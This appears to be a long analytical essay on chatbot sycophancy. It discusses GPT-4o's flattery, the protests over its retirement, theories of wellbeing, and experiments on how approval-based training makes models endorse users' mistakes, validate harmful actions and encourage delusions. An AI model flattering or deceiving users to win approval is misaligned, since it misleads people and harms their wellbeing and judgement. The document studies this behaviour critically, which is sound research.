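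This view also puts the blame on people who can do something about the problem, as the lawyers for Bowen Wan's parents do. Saying that a model "misread" its users can make a business decision sound like an accident.

A company can set the wrong target for two reasons. It may have made an honest mistake, taking a thumbs-up as a fair sign that a reply had helped, which it usually is for spreadsheet formulas. In that case the team, rather than the model, was wrong about what is good for users, or at least about how to measure it. Or the company may have made a commercial choice. Its staff knew that people can like a reply that does them no good, and preferred the target that brought users back. They didn't misread what was good for users, because they weren't trying to assess it when they set the target.

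OpenAI's actions in April 2025 fit either explanation. A company that believed users' approval was a sign that they benefited would have trusted good A/B test results over its testers' unease, and so would a company that cared only about return visits.

Documents from before the launch would help distinguish a mistake from a choice. Staff who argued that returning users must find the product useful were probably mistaken, but staff who predicted harm and responded with revenue figures were making a choice. It would also help to know whether the company ever checked its measure. A developer who honestly took approval for wellbeing would have reason to follow up some users after a few months, just as a doctor who prescribes a drug because it lowers blood pressure wants to find out whether patients live longer. The strongest evidence would be a case in which measures of approval and wellbeing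 conflicted and the company had to give one of them up.

OpenAI's later conduct offers a little evidence of that last kind, and it is mixed. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. Yet OpenAI kept offering GPT-4o to paying subscribers until February 2026. In November 2025 a member of its technical staff wrote on X that GPT-4o was "an insufficiently aligned model" and that he hoped it would die soon. An honest mistake about approval does not explain this very well, since people at the company had noticed the problem by then.

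In September 2025, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system might move sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model, regardless of which one the user had selected. Many subscribers objected, which suggests that OpenAI was willing to displease customers to protect people. Fear of losing in court could also explain the policy, since Adam Raine's parents had sued the company the month before. The most likely explanation is probably that people began by trusting a convenient measure of what is good for users and were slow to give it up because it was also good for business.

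Whichever story is true, the question of what the reward did to the model remains open. Someone who trains a dog to bite postmen is to blame for the bites, but the dog may either mistake postmen for intruders or just bite them. The comparison with a bathroom scale leaves out this question, because a scale has no concept of weight to corrupt.

A defender of the view can reply that it doesn't matter what changed inside the model, because the developer should correct the training target either way, and the flattery will then go. This would be a good reply if the right target were easy to find. But a developer who wants to reward wellbeing has to get judgements of wellbeing from somewhere. If they come from a model, as Barnett's argument suggests they could, it matters a great deal whether the model's idea of wellbeing is sound, even if OpenAI was entirely to blame for the April update.

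### Users got what they wanted

Many people did not think OpenAI had wronged them by making GPT-4o so agreeable. They thought it had wronged them by taking GPT-4o away.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, made it the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy at the launch. Within hours, thousands of people were protesting online, many under the hashtag #keep4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion and about 13% described depending on it for work, with some overlap. One user had named their companion Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". A student told Sam Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

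OpenAI gave way within days and brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their creative work and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. In the same announcement, on 29 January 2026, OpenAI said it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. If that figure includes people on the free version, who could not choose GPT-4o, it understates the model's popularity among those who could. Outside developers kept their access, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

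The protests suggest a simple defence of GPT-4o. The protesters wanted warmth, patience and encouragement, which the model gave them. If people's lives go well when they get what they want, then GPT-4o read its users correctly, and the company misread them when it replaced the model.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) takes a less flattering view of the protest and suggests interpreting it as grief caused by attachment, "not a rational assessment of capability loss". Wu's larger study makes this look too simple. It used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, to sort 61,846 posts by theme and reason. The posts came from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 22,879 posts that gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o, 36.7% cited trust or the relationship, 30.6% the style or quality of its replies, 29.2% users' rights and 28.2% the lack of an equivalent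 replacement. (A post could give two reasons.) Grief is also compatible with rational assessment, because someone who loses their main confidant has lost something even if the replacement is better at mathematics.

We can't tell from either study what ordinary users wanted. The posts Lai studied came from only 381 accounts, and the people in Wu's collection posted about ten times each on average. Still, some people clearly kept wanting GPT-4o for months.

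### Which desires count

Whether getting GPT-4o was good for the protesters depends on the version of the desire account. Even on the simplest version, which counts getting whatever a person wants now as good for them, some of the worst replies were bad for users. Allan Brooks kept asking for a reality check, Bowen Wan kept voicing concern about her plan, and most of the people who stayed after a manipulative farewell said again that they wanted to leave. The claim that users got what they wanted fits the protesters much better than it fits these users.

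Parfit's preferred version of the desire theory counts desires about one's life as a whole. The protesters' wish to keep GPT-4o lasted too long to be a whim, but a craving for Parfit's imaginary drug would last too. People who are hooked on something often wish they did not want it, whereas many of the protesters were glad of their attachment. One post Lai quotes calls it "a bond that matters". This counts in their favour, though people will also defend a harmful habit in public when someone has just taken it away.

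A third version counts only the desires a person would have if they knew the relevant facts. Suppose ChatGPT delights a user by telling them that their novel is brilliant. They presumably want to hear this because they want the novel to be good, or want an honest reader to think so. Most people would care much less about the compliment if they learned that the chatbot says much the same about most novels, and would also have praised a plan to throw the manuscript away, because they had assumed the compliment was an honest judgment.

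People usually stop wanting flattery once they are fully informed, but they may still want warmth. Someone awake at four in the morning may know exactly how a chatbot works and still want a kind reply. GPT-4o tended to supply flattery and warmth together, so a user who asks for it back may want either.

It is hard to tell how well informed the protesters were. Newspapers had been writing about GPT-4o's flattery since April, so many of them must have known its reputation and wanted it anyway. But users who know that a chatbot flatters people may not realize that it has flattered them. To test this, a researcher could show users the same chatbot praising someone else's much worse novel, or praising the opposite of the decision it had praised them for, and then ask whether they still valued what it had said to them.

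If users in the medication case knew how often people relapse without the drug, some would still want to stop and be encouraged, while others would want their prescription back. An assistant cannot tell which kind of user it is talking to without asking questions.

A weakness of this version is that somebody has to decide which facts are relevant. A critic who counts it as a fact that human friendship is worth more than a chatbot's is telling the user what is good rather than finding out what the user wants. The test is most trustworthy when it uses only plain facts, such as what the chatbot says to other people.

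A more suspicious critic would say that the protesters' desires shouldn't count at all, because GPT-4o produced them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model optimized for emotional attunement can influence its users so much that they oppose its retirement. The worry is reasonable, but it doesn't justify ignoring the protesters, since the same argument would dismiss people's attachment to good teachers and pet dogs, who also cause the attachment people feel to them. The critic would have to show that the protesters' desires depend on a false belief, and show this separately for comfort and for praise.

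### The charge of paternalism

Some protesters accused OpenAI of treating them like children. One post in Lai's study compares the company to a tyrant parent who yanks the plate away and says, "No, you don't know what you want. I know what you want!" Lai found that talk of lost choice was more closely associated with demands for rights than with expressions of grief. About half of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" made claims about rights or consent, compared with about 15% of the rest. That group is very small, and the posts cannot be used to determine whether losing the choice caused the demands.

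A company acts paternalistically if it overrides someone's choice for that person's own good. The retirement of GPT-4o does not obviously meet this definition. OpenAI said that few people still used the model and that it wanted to concentrate on the models most people use, and it endorsed "treating adults like adults" in the same post. Discontinuing a product for those reasons may annoy the people who liked it, but it isn't paternalistic. If OpenAI's unstated reason was that GPT-4o was bad for people, the charge of paternalism is fairer.

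Moving emotional conversations to another model is a better example of paternalism. The user had chosen GPT-4o, and OpenAI overrode that choice when it thought the user might need protecting. Even John Stuart Mill, who opposed paternalism, thought you could seize a man about to cross an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him. Someone in a suicidal crisis may be in that position, but most people having an emotional conversation are not. A company that can switch models during a chat can also tell users what worries it and let them decide.

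The charge has much less force against a model that declines to flatter. A friend who tells someone their novel needs work takes nothing away from them, and neither does an assistant that asks which tablets the user has stopped taking. The user can ignore the question, and if they answer, they may learn something that changes what they want. Anyone who thinks informed desires are the ones that matter should welcome this.

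### The model as a role-player

A more radical defense of the model is that it was only continuing the conversation it had been given, so it was not assessing anyone's good at all.

On the role-play account, a flattering chatbot is playing a part in a scene the user began, and it has no more misjudged what is good for the user than an actor playing Iago has misjudged what is good for Othello. A language model given the opening of a ghost story writes about ghosts, whatever the rest of its training text says about whether they exist. Similarly, when a user writes like a prophet, the model replies as a disciple would, and when a user announces a brave decision, it replies as a cheering friend would.

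This explanation fits companion apps best, where someone has written the character's part, as with the *Game of Thrones* character that urged Sewell Setzer to come home. A story is harder to interrupt once it is under way, which may also explain why a chatbot's own strange messages seem to have made further ones more likely in the logs of delusional conversations, and why Gemini dismissed Brooks's theory when given it fresh but drifted into encouraging a delusion in a later test.

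However, developers do not leave the choice of role to the user. They train the model to play an assistant who helps people, and playing that character requires some idea of what helps. If the character praises the user when a helpful person would ask a question, then training has either given it a poor idea of help or made praise part of the role. One can still ask whether the character misreads what is good for users.

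A defender could reply that the assistant is a thinly defined character, and that in a long enough conversation the story shapes the replies more than the character does. This is plausible for a conversation as long as Brooks's, but much less so for a short exchange like the one about the tablets, where there is hardly any story yet. It is also a weak defence of a general assistant, because if nothing about the user's good influenced the reply, the model lacked a concept of wellbeing in the sense of one that guides what it does.

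The role-play account predicts that if a model is mainly continuing a text, its replies should vary with the style of that text. For example, it should reply differently when a researcher presents the same facts about a user in the style of a hospital form, a diary or a motivational speech. And if the researcher writes some sceptical replies into the earlier part of the conversation, the model should stay sceptical, even though the user wants praise as much as before.

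### The user's claims as information

On a related account, the model treats what users tell it as information and trusts it too much. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) defend a version of this account for sycophancy about facts. They use "in-context updating" to mean that a model revises its answer based on what it reads during a conversation. This is usually good. If you tell an assistant that a meeting has moved to Thursday, it should believe you. Shapira and colleagues argue that factual sycophancy is the same process, except that the model gives an unsupported claim more weight than it deserves.

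One study added a sentence endorsing a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly. The sentence attributed the answer to the user ("I believe the answer is..."), a friend, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources or a lookup tool. The study tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, along with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models followed wrong answers from all of these sources, but they followed the credible sources far more often than they followed the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. However, an unsupported claim from the user moved the models more than one from a friend or stranger.

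In another test, the user and a credible source endorsed different wrong answers in the same prompt. When the models changed their answer, they sided with the source more often than with the user, in many cases by a large margin. This counts against the view that models simply agree with whoever is asking. But a user who writes "a university professor says C, I believe F" has raised the possibility of being wrong and may be happy to hear that the answer is C. The test would be harder if the user had also called the professor incompetent.

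Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the models' answers depended on who would see them. They told the models either that the user would read the answer or that only a private grader would, and in both cases said that only accuracy counted. The user's mistaken belief had about the same effect either way, and separate checks showed that the models understood the instructions. This is good evidence against the view that the models calculate what to say to a particular audience. It is weaker evidence against a trained habit of agreeing, because such a habit may persist even when the user won't see the answer.

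Reducing deference to users may do damage if that deference is part of a useful ability. The researchers compared how often models adopted a suggested answer, this time including questions that the model had got wrong and the suggestion would correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When the suggestion came from a credible source, Opus still adopted it only 27% of the time, while Sonnet adopted it 98% of the time. Part of Opus's apparent independence is therefore stubbornness. System prompts that warned models against agreeing too readily with the user also made them less responsive to reliable sources.

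### Removing a thousand weights

Shapira and colleagues examined two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, to see whether the two behaviours share any mechanism. For each weight *w*, one of the numbers that training adjusts, they estimated how setting it to zero would change the loss ℓ, which rises as a sycophantic reply becomes less likely. The estimate is −*w* × ∂ℓ/∂*w*, where ∂ℓ/∂*w* is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. A large positive value means that the reply would become less likely without the weight. They averaged this estimate over 512 examples of sycophancy, excluded the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers, and set the 1,000 highest-scoring of the rest to zero, about one in ten million of the weights they could have chosen.

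On new questions with the same kinds of prompt, Llama gave way to the user 37.5% of the time, down from 57.4%, and Qwen 29.4%, down from 51.3%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size made almost no difference. The models' other abilities changed little, but the models became worse at accepting corrections. When Llama had started out wrong, a correct statement from a reliable source multiplied the odds it gave to the right answer by roughly 460 before the change and by about 17 afterwards.

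The researchers then selected 1,000 weights again, using only examples in which the model followed a reliable source and the user made no claim. Between 30% and 39% of these weights were also in the original selection. The overlap was 70% to 85% when they repeated the original selection with different examples of sycophancy, and about 1% when they selected weights for plain factual recall. So the weights involved in sycophancy and in following a reliable source are only partly the same.

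It is less clear that the shared part weighs evidence. Some prompts expressed only a wish, such as "I'd be pleased if you said" followed by a wrong answer, and a wish is not evidence about a scientific question. Yet Llama gave in to wishes 57.7% of the time, about as often as it gave in to beliefs and doubts. Qwen gave in to wishes 73.6% of the time, considerably more often than to beliefs and doubts. The comparison is rough because the prompts also differed in format, and the larger commercial models were not given this test. But removing the 1,000 weights reduced this behaviour too. Perhaps those weights support a cruder tendency to go along with whatever answer the prompt favours, which would look like trust when the prompt cites a textbook and like flattery when it expresses a hope.

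The account explains praise and validation least well. Removing the weights did not reduce the models' praise for people's work. Llama's average score for positive feedback on mathematics, arguments and poems went from 49.4 to 49.9, and Qwen's rose from 42.2 to 47.9. On the open-ended questions of the ELEPHANT test of social sycophancy, Llama's average fell only from 93.7 to 92.7 and Qwen's from 96.3 to 94.7. ELEPHANT might miss a small change in tone, since it records whether a reply validates the user and not how warmly. But the feedback scores did not fall either, although they had plenty of room to. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they found no consistent evidence of a shared mechanism, and suggest that "sycophancy" may refer to several different things.

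This is roughly what one would expect from the replies. A model that trusts its users too much might accept that stopping the tablets was safe because the user seemed sure of it, which would explain why it gave no warning. But that trust would not explain why it said it was proud of the user, who had offered no evidence that pride was warranted, only a wish for support. A model could also believe everything in the message, including that the user felt wonderful, and still ask what the tablets were for.

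## Whether what users approve of comes apart from what is good for them

Most explanations of flattery depend on people sometimes approving of replies that are bad for them. If users reliably marked down bad advice, a company could reward thumbs-up ratings without doing much harm. The lawsuits and chat logs suggest that users do sometimes approve of harmful replies, but most of this evidence comes from people for whom something had gone badly wrong. Since 2025, researchers have also run controlled experiments on ordinary users.

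### How often chatbots take the user's side

One of the largest of these studies, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Science* in March 2026. A preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) came out in October 2025 with two of the three experiments.

The researchers first measured how often 11 models endorse something that a user has done or plans to do. Four were commercial models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The other seven were open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. All of them are now more than a year old. The models answered three sets of prompts:

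- 3,027 requests for personal advice, each paired with a human answer. Nearly all the human answers were highly rated Reddit comments, and 39 came from professional advice columnists.
- 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every case the forum's verdict was yes.
- 6,560 sentences from an advice forum that mention a potentially harmful action, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

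GPT-4o classified each reply to the advice requests and the harmful actions as explicitly endorsing the action, explicitly not endorsing it, or taking no explicit position. The endorsement rate is the share of replies that endorsed the action, among those that took an explicit position. On the advice requests, it was 39% for the human answers and between 77% and 94% for the models.

In *Science*, Cheng and colleagues write that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". This is a gap in percentage points, though press reports have differed over what it means. In the preprint, the models endorsed users' actions about 87% of the time on average, 48 points above the human rate of about 39%. They therefore endorsed users more than twice as often as people did. A relative increase of 49% would have put their rate at about 58%.

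These rates exclude replies that took no explicit position, which made up 57% to 86% of replies, depending on the model, and 68% of human replies. When all replies are counted, people endorsed the user's action 12% of the time, GPT-4o 19% and GPT-5 39%, but two of the smaller models endorsed it about as often as people did. The more consistent difference was that every model objected less often than people. Human advisers explicitly declined to endorse the action in 19% of all their replies, while no model did so in more than about 7%.

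On the Reddit disputes, the models sided with the user in 51% of cases. The human figure is zero because the researchers chose only posts where the forum had blamed the writer. The models could give only a verdict, and random answers would have favoured the user 50% of the time, so we can't tell from this result alone whether the models were biased towards the user or judged poorly. When the models answered freely, they sided with the user 56% of the time. The models endorsed the harmful actions 47% of the time on average, ranging from 22% for Qwen to 71% for DeepSeek, but there were no human answers for comparison.

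None of this shows that the endorsements harmed anyone. Anonymous commenters may be harsher than is good for the people they advise, and 39% doesn't measure how much endorsement people need.

### Agreement in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the writer of one of four Reddit posts. In all four cases, the forum had blamed the writer and GPT-4o had sided with the writer. Each participant read a reply that agreed with the writer or with the forum. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's conduct either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

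The table gives the estimated effect of agreement compared with disagreement, in points on scales that run up to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, stated source varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
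| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of asking it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chats, a chatbot's agreement raised people's average conviction that they were right by about 25%, lowered their willingness to make amends by about 10% and raised their stated likelihood of returning by 13%. The effects on judgement were larger for imagined conflicts, perhaps because people have firmer views about their own. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute, and 75% of those whose chatbot had disagreed with them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose chatbot had agreed.

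A warm, chatty tone made no significant difference to either judgement, and neither did whether participants thought the reply came from a person or an AI system. They trusted the supposed AI less and rated its replies lower, but its replies influenced them just as much.

People also seem bad at noticing when a chatbot is taking their side. In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues report that 7% of participants whose chatbot agreed with them described it as objective or unbiased when writing about it, as did 8% of those whose chatbot disagreed. The agreeing chatbot mentioned the other person's point of view in fewer than a tenth of its messages, so participants saw little that might have made them suspicious.

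The main weakness of the experiments is that they had no neutral chatbot. One version always took the participant's side and the other always opposed them, so the results do not show how much of the difference came from agreement and how much from disagreement. The researchers tried neutral replies, but participants often read them as approval. The agreeing chatbot was realistic, since GPT-4o and GPT-5 endorsed the user about as often as it did when given the same conversations without special instructions.

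It is also unclear who was in the wrong in the live chats. The researchers asked for conflicts in which either side might have a case, such as leaving a sibling out of a small party. Some participants who felt less sure of themselves after talking to the disapproving chatbot had probably done nothing wrong. The live experiment measured only whether people intended to make amends, and an apology can reward a bully as well as save a friendship.

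Even so, the experiments support the claim that users' approval is a poor measure of good advice about a quarrel. Because the researchers assigned the chatbots at random, people whose chatbot agreed with them were on average no more in the right than the others, yet they rated their chatbot as better and more trustworthy. A model trained on those ratings would have learned to agree with users regardless of the facts.

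People's preference for agreement was modest. In the live chats, they rated a chatbot that treated their conduct as morally unacceptable about half a point lower for quality. Developers might therefore lose less approval than they fear by letting a model disagree politely. But training can amplify a small preference that appears in millions of comparisons.

### How agreeable evidence misleads a careful person

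Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show mathematically that an agreeable chatbot can mislead someone who has no vanity, so these results need not be due to vanity.

They imagine a person who weighs several hypotheses and updates the probability of each by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs on evidence. After seeing initial data *d*₀, the person gives each hypothesis *h* a probability *p*(*h* | *d*₀). The person then picks a guess, *g*, at random according to these probabilities and tells the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot ignores *g* and supplies evidence drawn from the world. As this evidence accumulates, the person's confidence shifts to whichever hypothesis fits the world best.

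A sycophantic chatbot instead draws its evidence from *p*(*d* | *g*), so it supplies what we would expect to see if the guess were true. The person treats the new item, *d*₁, as ordinary evidence. By Bayes' rule, their new probability for *h* is *p*(*d*₁ | *h*) *p*(*h* | *d*₀) divided by the total probability of seeing *d*₁, which is the sum of *p*(*d*₁ | *k*) *p*(*k* | *d*₀) over every hypothesis *k*. The chance that the chatbot supplies *d*₁ is the sum of *p*(*d*₁ | *g*) *p*(*g* | *d*₀) over every possible guess, which is the same number. When we average the new probability over everything the chatbot might supply, the two sums cancel, leaving *p*(*h* | *d*₀), the probability the person started with.

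Suppose a hundred people each think there is a 70% chance that their psychiatrist misdiagnosed them. About seventy tell a chatbot they were misdiagnosed, and it keeps giving them evidence of misdiagnosis. The other thirty or so say the diagnosis was right, and it keeps giving them evidence for that. The average belief in misdiagnosis is still about 70%, but nearly everyone is now certain, and nobody has learned anything about their own case.

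The only mistake these people make is to assume that the chatbot's evidence is an unselected sample from the world. Someone who knew how the chatbot chose its evidence would ignore it. The analysis therefore applies to chatbots that select supporting facts or examples, and less clearly to those that only offer praise. "I am so proud of you" is not evidence about a diagnosis, although a user might take it as a sign that a knowledgeable adviser approves.

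To test the idea, Batista and Griffiths had 557 people play a guessing game adapted from a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. A typical wrong guess is narrower, such as "increases by two". In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence.

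When the chatbot had no special instructions, only 5.9% of participants found the rule, and average confidence rose by 5.4 points. Telling it to choose sequences that fitted the person's guess gave similar results, with 8.4% finding the rule and confidence rising by 9.5 points. When it gave random even numbers, 29.5% found the rule and confidence fell by 56.8 points, which was appropriate because most of these participants were still wrong.

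Not every comparison came out as predicted. The rule was found by 14.1% of people who saw sequences chosen to break their guess, not significantly more than the 8.4% who found it with sequences chosen to fit their guess. A chatbot told to make people feel intelligent and correct did no worse than the ordinary one, and 11.8% of the people who used it found the rule. In this game, the choice of examples seems to have mattered more than the compliments. The ordinary GPT-5.1's examples may not have been an attempt to please either, since Batista and Griffiths suggest that a model may treat a stated guess as a request for examples that match it.

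### A month of daily chats

We can learn little from a single conversation about how a chatbot affects someone who uses it every day. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, who asked 981 people to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

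By the end, participants were slightly less lonely on average and socialised slightly less. Both measures fell by about 0.02 points, loneliness on a scale of 1 to 4 and socialising on a scale of 0 to 5. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain either change.

People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. This is the trial's most alarming result, but the researchers did not assign how long people chatted, so the extra time may not have caused these differences. A breakup in the second week, for example, could make someone lonelier and also lead them to talk to the chatbot more.

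Fang and colleagues' results for the engaging voice complicate the idea that whatever holds people's attention is bad for them. People used this voice the most, for 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. Yet at equal amounts of use, they were slightly less lonely than text users and less dependent on the chatbot by 0.11 points on a five-point scale. This comparison is hard to interpret because the voice itself probably made people talk for longer, and the advantage faded with heavier use.

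### Liking and wanting

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, changed the chatbot's behaviour more directly. They found a direction in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, that corresponded to seeking a relationship with the user. Adding this direction made the model warmer, more personal and more likely to claim to have feelings and experiences, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. They produced five versions of the model by adding or subtracting different amounts.

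They assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions for five- to ten-minute conversations every weekday for four weeks. The design was partly meant to separate liking from wanting, which psychologists treat as distinct. Liking is the pleasure something gives, and wanting is the urge to have more of it. The two usually go together, but in addiction people can want something more while enjoying it less.

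At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the relationship-seeking versions and grew to like the cold ones. They never rated the relationship-seeking versions as significantly more helpful.

Attachment did not fade in the same way. Each week participants rated how sad they felt when conversations ended, and their ratings over the month averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions. The sadness grew over the four weeks with all versions, and somewhat faster with the warm ones. People who had used the warm versions also scored about 6 points higher on interest in AI companionship afterwards. Meanwhile, their sense that the chatbot understood them declined.

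Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version rather than a cold one, one more will show this pattern. The figure is one in 11 when a warm version used for emotional conversations is compared with a cold one used to discuss politics. They call the pattern a signal of dependency, which may be too strong, because much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, and feeling a little sad about that does not amount to addiction.

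The warm versions improved people's mood immediately after a conversation by 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit shrank over the month. They made no detectable difference to emotional health, which combined scores for depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, or to social health, which combined loneliness and social contact. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a 95% interval from 0.05 standard deviations worse to 0.05 better, so any average effect on it was probably very small.

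The trial therefore found that people liked the warm versions without benefiting from them. Although it did not find that these versions harmed people, the result undermines the assumption that users like a chatbot because it is good for them. Early ratings can also mislead a developer who cares only about approval, since ratings from a first conversation overstated how much people would like the warm versions a month later.

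Kirk and colleagues also found that people who talked to a chatbot about their emotions for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed British politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with a separate group of 1,506 people who had talked to a chatbot only once, those who discussed their emotions did no worse, while those who discussed politics did better. This suggests that talking about emotions neither helped nor directly harmed people, although the researchers did not randomly assign people to the month-long and single-conversation groups.

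### Evidence of benefit

Kirk and colleagues cite other studies that found better mood, less loneliness and fewer suicidal thoughts among people who use chatbots, and Fang and colleagues cite similar findings from short-term use. The month-long trials do not refute these findings. They recruited mostly from the general population, and 71.5% of the participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial had never used a companion app. An isolated person who chooses a companion may gain more from it than someone who talks to one because a researcher asked them to. Kirk and colleagues also note that their chatbot imitated a general assistant, not a system trained for therapy.

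An isolated user may also be easier to harm. The review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* separates risks researchers have observed, such as emotional reliance among some heavy users, from risks inferred from companies' incentives to keep people engaged. It treats the inferred risks as hypotheses to test, which seems right for claims about users of companion chatbots as a whole.

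### What the measures assume

Whether each of these outcomes counts as good or bad depends on one's view of what makes a life go well. Mood after a conversation matters most directly to hedonists, as do depression and loneliness scores, which record how people felt over a longer period. On these measures, the warm chatbots produced a brief gain but no lasting benefit.

On a simple desire account, getting what you want is good for you. A user's sadness at the end of a chat then shows that they had something they wanted, and a stronger wish for AI companionship is harmless if they can satisfy it. Parfit's example of an addictive drug, which someone craves and can always get but doesn't enjoy, suggests why this is hard to accept, particularly in the case of people who enjoy the chatbot less each week.

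If knowledge is on the list of things that are good for people, finding the right rule in a guessing game is good in itself. If good relationships are on the list, so are apologising and seeing friends, though a hedonist could value them for the happiness they bring. How to interpret the results on quarrels depends quite a lot on one's theory of what is good for people, because someone who wrongly believes they won an argument may be happy about it.

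The main results provide little evidence about what people would want if they knew the facts. Cheng and colleagues came close to testing this, because at the end of the live experiment they told participants that the researchers had chosen the chatbot's stance in advance. They could easily have asked participants then whether they would still go back to the chatbot, to test whether their approval lasted once they knew this.

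Effects over years are harder to establish. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people spent an average of about two and a half hours with the chatbot over the month, and in Kirk's trial they spent at most three and a half. Allan Brooks spent some 300 hours with ChatGPT in three weeks. Effects that average out to zero after a few hours of use could be large after hundreds, or large for a few people and absent for the rest.

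We also cannot assume the four-week trends will continue. The warm chatbots' appeal fell steadily over twenty sessions, but it might level off in the third month, or people might get bored and leave. Outside a trial, people who stop enjoying a chatbot can quit, so those still using it after two years will be an unusual group. Some will have stayed because it helps them and others because they find it hard to stop.

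## How training on approval produces flattery

In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, people only modestly preferred a chatbot that took their side. It is not obvious that training on such a preference could turn a model with a sound idea of wellbeing into a flatterer. Researchers have studied this question through the ratings that developers collect, the mathematics of training, and models trained on the approval of simulated users.

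### What raters reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested assistants that are long out of date, but newer studies still build on its methods. The researchers took 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data, in which crowdworkers had chosen the better reply in each pair. They had GPT-4 compare the replies on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, better written or closer to the user's beliefs, and fitted a statistical model to predict the crowdworkers' choices from these features. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices in pairs held back for testing, roughly as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

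Whether a reply matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of a rater's choice. The effect was small, since no single feature changed the chance that a rater preferred a reply by more than about six percentage points, other things being equal. Raters also favoured truthful replies, and this preference conflicts with the first when the user is wrong.

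Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and scored replies to them with the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. A persuasive endorsement of the misconception outscored a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually outscored the endorsement, but for the misconceptions that Claude 2 was most likely to judge true, the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. This was a hard test because the researchers had picked each endorsement from 4,096 attempts for its high score on a similar reward model.

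The same reward model favoured less sycophantic replies, without retraining, when the researchers began the conversation with an added exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. The model evidently had some of the information needed to mark down falsehoods, but its ordinary scores made too little use of it.

Optimizing for those scores had mixed effects. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to praise arguments that users said they liked and to repeat users' mistakes. But when the researchers instead picked the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies from an earlier model, some kinds of sycophancy fell. The model was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so rewards cannot fully explain it.

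*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 saved versions of open models for sycophancy. Models trained only to predict text rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, but every post-trained version did so. Some of those versions had been post-trained only on example conversations, so the habit may begin before anyone rewards approval. When the user named an alternative answer, most of the post-trained models gave up answers they were confident in as often as ones they were unsure of. If uncertainty alone explained this, they would have given up the unsure answers more often.

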